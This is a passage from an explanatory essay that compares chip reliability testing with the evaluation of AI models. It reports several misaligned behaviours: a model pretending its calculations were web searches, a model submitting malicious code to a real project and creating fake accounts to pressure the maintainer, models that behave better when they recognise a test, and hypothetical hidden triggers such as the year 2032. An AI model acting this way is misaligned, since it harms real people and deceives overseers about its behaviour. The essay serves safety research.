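Discovering an unknown behaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. When Williams and colleagues planned their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed it would reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples. To be almost certain of getting ten from about 700,000 answers, they needed the behaviour to occur 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 answers, which is the limit of about 0.003% mentioned earlier. The rule of three would give a limit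 of one in 230,000 for the same sample, but it applies only if the auditors would recognise the behaviour from a single case.

### Calculator hacking

Across these releases, the team knows of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic. This was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found this behaviour, so the method would have revealed the problem in advance. However, finding one fairly common behaviour is only weak evidence about how many others the audit would find.

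Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11 cases per 100,000 answers, but it rose. A forecast of no change would have been only about three times too low.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They concluded that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Chip manufacturers have a similar problem, because a fault that depends on its surroundings may not appear when a test recreates them imperfectly.

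This is harder to fix for agents, which edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For a test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the team therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses. Another model was then used to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would be chance.

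Outside researchers can't see the private conversations, which puts them in much the same position as a chip manufacturer. Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### Failures found in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the model and began monitoring whole sessions before restoring limited access. In Google's classification of returned chips, this would count as a test gap that the manufacturer fixed.

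Long tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, and they also put it in situations that short tests never reach. The defective servers that made errors only after long sequences of instructions also failed under conditions that short tests don't create. Even a very large set of short questions could miss failures of this kind.

Operators of language models could also apply the reasoning behind Google's crash rule. If bad answers to many different kinds of request all come from one server, the server is probably at fault. If they come from every server but concern only one kind of request, the weights or the system prompt are more likely causes. An operator would need the server records suggested earlier for detecting drift, as well as some initial sign of trouble, which may be missed when the failure is a false statement in a fluent answer rather than a crash.

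Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, possibly because some of them misjudged what the test was about. Similarly, very harsh test conditions can make a healthy chip fail.

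### Tests that resemble one another

Mitra and colleagues note that chip manufacturers and data centres sometimes use tests that are too similar, which makes it harder to estimate how many defective chips escape. The method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake helps show why. They mark one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 defective chips, and each of two tests catches 500 of them. If the tests are independent, about 250 chips will fail both. The estimated total is then 500 × 500/250, or 1,000, which is correct. If the tests are similar, perhaps 450 chips will fail both, and the estimate drops to 500 × 500/450, or about 556. Together the tests have caught 550 different chips, so the engineers would conclude that about 6 had escaped, when in fact 450 had.

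Google's system-level tests sometimes found fewer and fewer defective chips over time, as if few were left, until further tests found many more.

The danger is greater for language models because a developer can train a model on material that resembles the test, whereas a factory's choice of test doesn't change a chip's flaws. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that training on cases like those in one test improved a model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Without the audits, the improvement would have looked general. OpenAI's new tests for long tasks carry a similar risk. If the company trains a model until it passes them, passing may show only that the training removed the failures that inspired the tests.

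Deployment Simulation has a less obvious form of this problem because Williams and colleagues use the same automated graders before and after a release. If the graders miss half the cases of some misbehaviour, they will probably miss about half in both measurements, and the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well the simulation predicts what the graders will find after release. Only human checks or a different kind of grader could show how much the graders miss.

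OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches that the company now uses together: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and in use, which includes Deployment Simulation, and adversarial audits that look for weaknesses. These approaches probably overlap less than three sets of fixed tests would, but the same company designs them all.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which researchers from Transluce, an outside group, will work inside OpenAI. They will assess how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it). It would be especially useful to know how many failures an independently written test finds that OpenAI's own tests missed, because a test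 similar to OpenAI's would undercount them.

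## Where does the comparison between hardware and neural networks break down?

Even a well-designed outside test can mislead if it relies on something that is true of hardware but not of neural networks. Most chip tests assume that defects differ from one chip to the next, that engineers know the right output, and that a chip works the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Language models can violate all three assumptions, which sometimes makes a method useless and at other times only limits what the result shows.

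### The same fault in every copy

A language model's learned faults resemble design errors more than manufacturing defects, which affect individual chips. Every copy of the model has the same learned faults, so burn-in and voting among copies can't remove them.

Hardware has design errors too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the usual reliability calculations for hardware ignore these errors, which is reasonable only if the design is simple. Engineers have mostly encountered design errors in complex software. The best-known requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but it excludes software faults because, according to the certification guidelines, no available method could demonstrate such a figure for software.

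Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester knew nothing about its reliability beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of a further time t without a failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, so establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours takes a billion hours of testing. The same rule applies to queries. If a network passes a test of a million queries without a failure, it has an even chance of handling the next million without one. At a billion queries a day, users send a million in about a minute and a half.

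A tester can claim more only with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the developer's record. But even if all n of the developer's earlier products met the requirement, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, which is only five in six after four successes.

Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. The chip maker in the burn-in example needed only 19,100 more clean chips after a fix. But further training changes weights that a language model uses for every task, so clean results from before the training may no longer count.

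In 1993, Butler and Finelli estimated how long such tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

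A language model can be copied exactly, so a developer can spread a test of it over thousands of machines. But models are used so heavily that this advantage is largely offset. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails at most once a year across all its use requires testing it on about three years' worth of traffic without a failure.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and stood by its basic message. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each output is right. People who test language models have met the same problem with the judges that grade outputs. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what a test can establish, since that depends on the system and the evidence available.

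A more recent reply is that many claims don't need to be so strong. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies software reliability methods to language models and proposes making claims about particular users and tasks. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A hundred such faults add 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that appears every five years adds 0.2. The rare faults hardly matter to one user, but across 1.8 million users each of them would cause a failure about once a day, so the developer can't ignore them if the failure is dangerous.

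Littlewood and Strigini's solution was to avoid relying on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reaches a similar conclusion about AI, that test environments should prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

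In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that software fails because of particular combinations of events, and has no clear equivalent of heat or load that engineers can raise to cause failures sooner. This objection may be weaker for neural networks than for ordinary software, because amplification is something close to an equivalent. However, researchers have used amplification to estimate failure rates only on small models.

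### Failures without a specification

Unlike a chip, a chatbot has no specification that gives the right output for every input. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why this matters. He worked for six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they could predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They designed tests to measure the device against these predictions, so a device could pass a test and still reveal a gap in their understanding if the measurements differed from what they had predicted.

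Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Still, an AGI capable of irreversible harm would have to behave well the first time it could cause it, just as the instrument had to work on its first trip into the corona. Byrnes calls the engineers' methods the bare minimum for such a task, but says he doesn't know how to apply them to AGI.

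One commenter suggests specifying only the unwanted outcomes. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, engineers can aim to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, without describing everything the device should do. Byrnes answers that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. He adds that asking it to follow the spirit of the list is no easier than asking it not to do bad things.

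The lack of a full specification is a stronger objection to controlling an AI with rules than to measuring one kind of failure. Jones and colleagues could estimate how often a model gives instructions for making chlorine gas without defining good behaviour in general, but their result covers only that failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for limiting the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, but the method needs one function to detect whether an output contains a failure and another to check whether that kind has appeared before. The lack of a full specification therefore rules out a single failure rate for all bad behaviour, but not a rate for a behaviour that testers can define.

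Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want the definition to cover how a system uses its memory, tools and permissions, as well as its final answer. They consider the established principles of reliability engineering a usable foundation but call for new measurements.

Another commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may still fail at high speed in cold rain, and engineers who can't test it in those conditions need to understand it well enough to predict how it will behave.

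In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil engineer argues for borrowing some ideas from reliability engineering. The most useful of these ideas is the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it's needed. In a refinery, a stuck emergency valve can turn an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

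Testers can make some hidden failures in a model evident by giving it an opportunity to deceive them. But if developers then train the model to pass those tests, they may also teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would hide the failure again. The engineer's distinction between hidden and evident failures fits this case well, and it implies that developers should keep some tests out of training.

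Putting numbers on the risk is harder. By the engineer's rough estimate, a well-run refinery accepts at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that any one hazard will kill someone. Refineries can base such estimates on decades of records and detailed models of how accidents happen. The engineer considers human extinction very likely if anyone builds AI smarter than people, but there are no past cases to count, so the article uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, 5% to 10%. Extinction is a well-defined outcome, but this number is a summary of opinions, not a failure rate. The engineer concludes that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI.

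### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in use because something in the test reveals that it is a test. A UK AISI investigation from October 2026 shows how hard this effect is to measure.

In July, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access enabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

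Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either asked the model about the situation or let it continue while a simulator supplied the results of its actions.

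When asked, Mythos 5 usually said after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples with an added section saying "DO NOT ATTACK". A test that only asked questions would have made the model look much safer than it was.

The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked in its chain of thought for the main reason when it didn't:

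| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
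| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show why the reason for a zero matters. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier.

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say confidently whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

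Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction w of runs and never attacks in those runs. Its attack rate in the other runs is then the observed rate divided by 1 − w. If the observed rate is 0.3%, the rate without suspicion would be 0.6% when w is 50% and 30% when w is 99%.

A test can also overestimate how often a model would attack real targets. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might have attacked less if it had treated the targets as real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such misbehaviour as important evidence. During the original incident, Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated even though they were real people.

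Except where models were asked directly, all these awareness figures depend on what the models write down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. A model might recognise a test without showing it in its reasoning. More realistic tests should help. Another model already found it hard to tell OpenAI's simulated coding sessions from real ones, but this doesn't prove that the tested model's behaviour was unaffected.

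Chip engineers have a related problem with hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added to a chip during design or manufacture. This comparison is ours, not the institute's. The attacker usually makes the Trojan respond to a very rare event so that ordinary tests won't set it off. If the trigger is a specific 64-bit number, a random input has about one chance in 18 billion billion of matching it. A Trojan can also stay inactive whenever the chip is in the mode that factories use for scan tests.

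High fault coverage gives little protection against a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip, because engineers derive the list of faults from the intended design, which doesn't include the Trojan. They therefore use other methods, such as comparing a chip's power use with that of a trusted one, or taking a few chips apart and photographing the circuits to check them against the design. Developers rarely have a trusted model with the same abilities to compare with, and they have no design that specifies what a network's weights should be. Someone also has to design a Trojan to escape tests, whereas training could produce a model that behaves differently in tests without anyone intending it.

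If a model recognises a test, a low failure rate on that test may not hold in real use, and running the same test more times won't fix this. Any failures that testers do observe are still useful, especially if they can be reproduced in a setting the model doesn't appear to recognise.

### Users who look for failures

A failure rate measured in testing predicts the rate in use only if the inputs are distributed in much the same way in both. Finding a weakness in a memory cell doesn't change its manufacturing variations, but people who want a chatbot to break its rules try many prompts and share the ones that work, which can make those prompts more common in use than they were in testing.

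Suppose one in ten million ordinary queries causes a failure. A billion queries a day would then produce about 100 failures. If a thousand people learn a wording that always causes the failure and each send it ten times a day, they will add 10,000 failures a day. The failure rate rises about a hundredfold even though the model hasn't changed.

Forecasts based on the largest elicitation probabilities don't solve this, because they assume queries like those in the test. An attacker can read each answer and adjust the next prompt. Zhao distinguishes reliability, which depends on a stated pattern of use, from security against attackers, which needs a separate argument.

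Rowhammer is a partial parallel from hardware. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. A program that accesses one row over and over can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Ordinary programs rarely do this, so a test based on typical use would have found a failure rate close to zero. Researchers described the effect publicly in 2014, and the next year a team at Google used it to take control of a computer's operating system. Manufacturers added circuits to protect the rows next to heavily used ones, but in 2020 researchers found access patterns that bypassed this protection.

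The vulnerable bits differ between memory chips, so an attacker usually has to search for them on each machine. With a language model, one person can find a prompt that works on every copy. Fixing the model can also be harder than refreshing a few rows of memory. Byrnes points out that after years of work, nobody has made a language model that can't be jailbroken.

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic still helps predict accidents, as long as the developer keeps taking fresh samples, but it can't predict how often attackers will succeed. Testers can instead measure how much time and skill it takes to find a working attack. If ten experts fail to find one in a month, that is some evidence that attackers with similar skills and resources would probably struggle too, but it doesn't give a probability of failure per query.

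### Triggers that never occur in a test

Even with honest users, the test may lack the one condition that causes the failure. Forecasts can miss a rare type of query for this reason, but a larger sample might include it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example in which sampling might never find the failure. A model looks for clues about the current year in everything it reads. It behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

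An engineer who suspected such a fault in a computer could set its clock forward. A language model has to infer the date from text, so a tester would have to write convincing documents from 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could notice that the events don't fit. A model could be even harder to test if it responded only to inputs whose cryptographic hash begins with a long run of zeros, because a practical search would again fail to find one.

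Hilton therefore wants to examine the model's internals, where an analyst might see the branch that leads to the bad behaviour and remove it. The analyst might only need to randomise the details that are hard to guess, such as the president's name, so that a few combinations would convince the model, rather than write one perfectly convincing document.

Suppose a model fails when three independent checks all pass, and each check passes in one of 1,000 randomised documents. All three pass together in only one in a billion, so a test of a million documents would almost certainly show no failure. But each check would pass about 1,000 times in that test. An analyst who could see that the three checks together cause the failure could estimate its probability without ever observing it.

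A listener at Hilton's talk asked how anyone would find a set of documents that contains the trigger. Randomising details helps only if the tester has some idea of what to randomise. Hilton acknowledged that other ways of searching for bad behaviour also depend on thinking of plausible situations. The experimental evidence is also weak so far, since importance sampling did better than the methods based on internal activity in his tests with Wu. His group has since moved to simpler networks, and conjectures that a method exploiting a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling.

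Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on the problem for testers who see only inputs and outputs. Suppose the trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of inputs in use, and L is the difference in failure rate between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. For a test of m random inputs, the average error of any estimate can be at least

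(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but 10% of real inputs, and a dangerous model always fails when it appears. That model would fail 10% of the time in use. A test of 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing the trigger, in which case the dangerous model would give the same results as a safe one. By the formula, any way of estimating the failure rate from this test will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

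Because of this, no method that uses only the test's inputs and outputs, including the rule of three, can predict failures in use. The rule of three still gives a correct limit on the failure rate for inputs like those in the test.

Srivastava also proves that a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, can make an accurate estimate possible. The number of samples that is enough is

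18 ln(12/η)/(γ²e²)

where e is the largest acceptable error, η is the chance of exceeding it, and γ is the quality of the probe, up to 1 for a perfect one. With γ = 0.8, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Getting within a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many, so the probe doesn't make very small failure rates easy to measure. The analyst in this set-up can also draw samples from real use. For Hilton's model, samples from before 2032 wouldn't contain the trigger.
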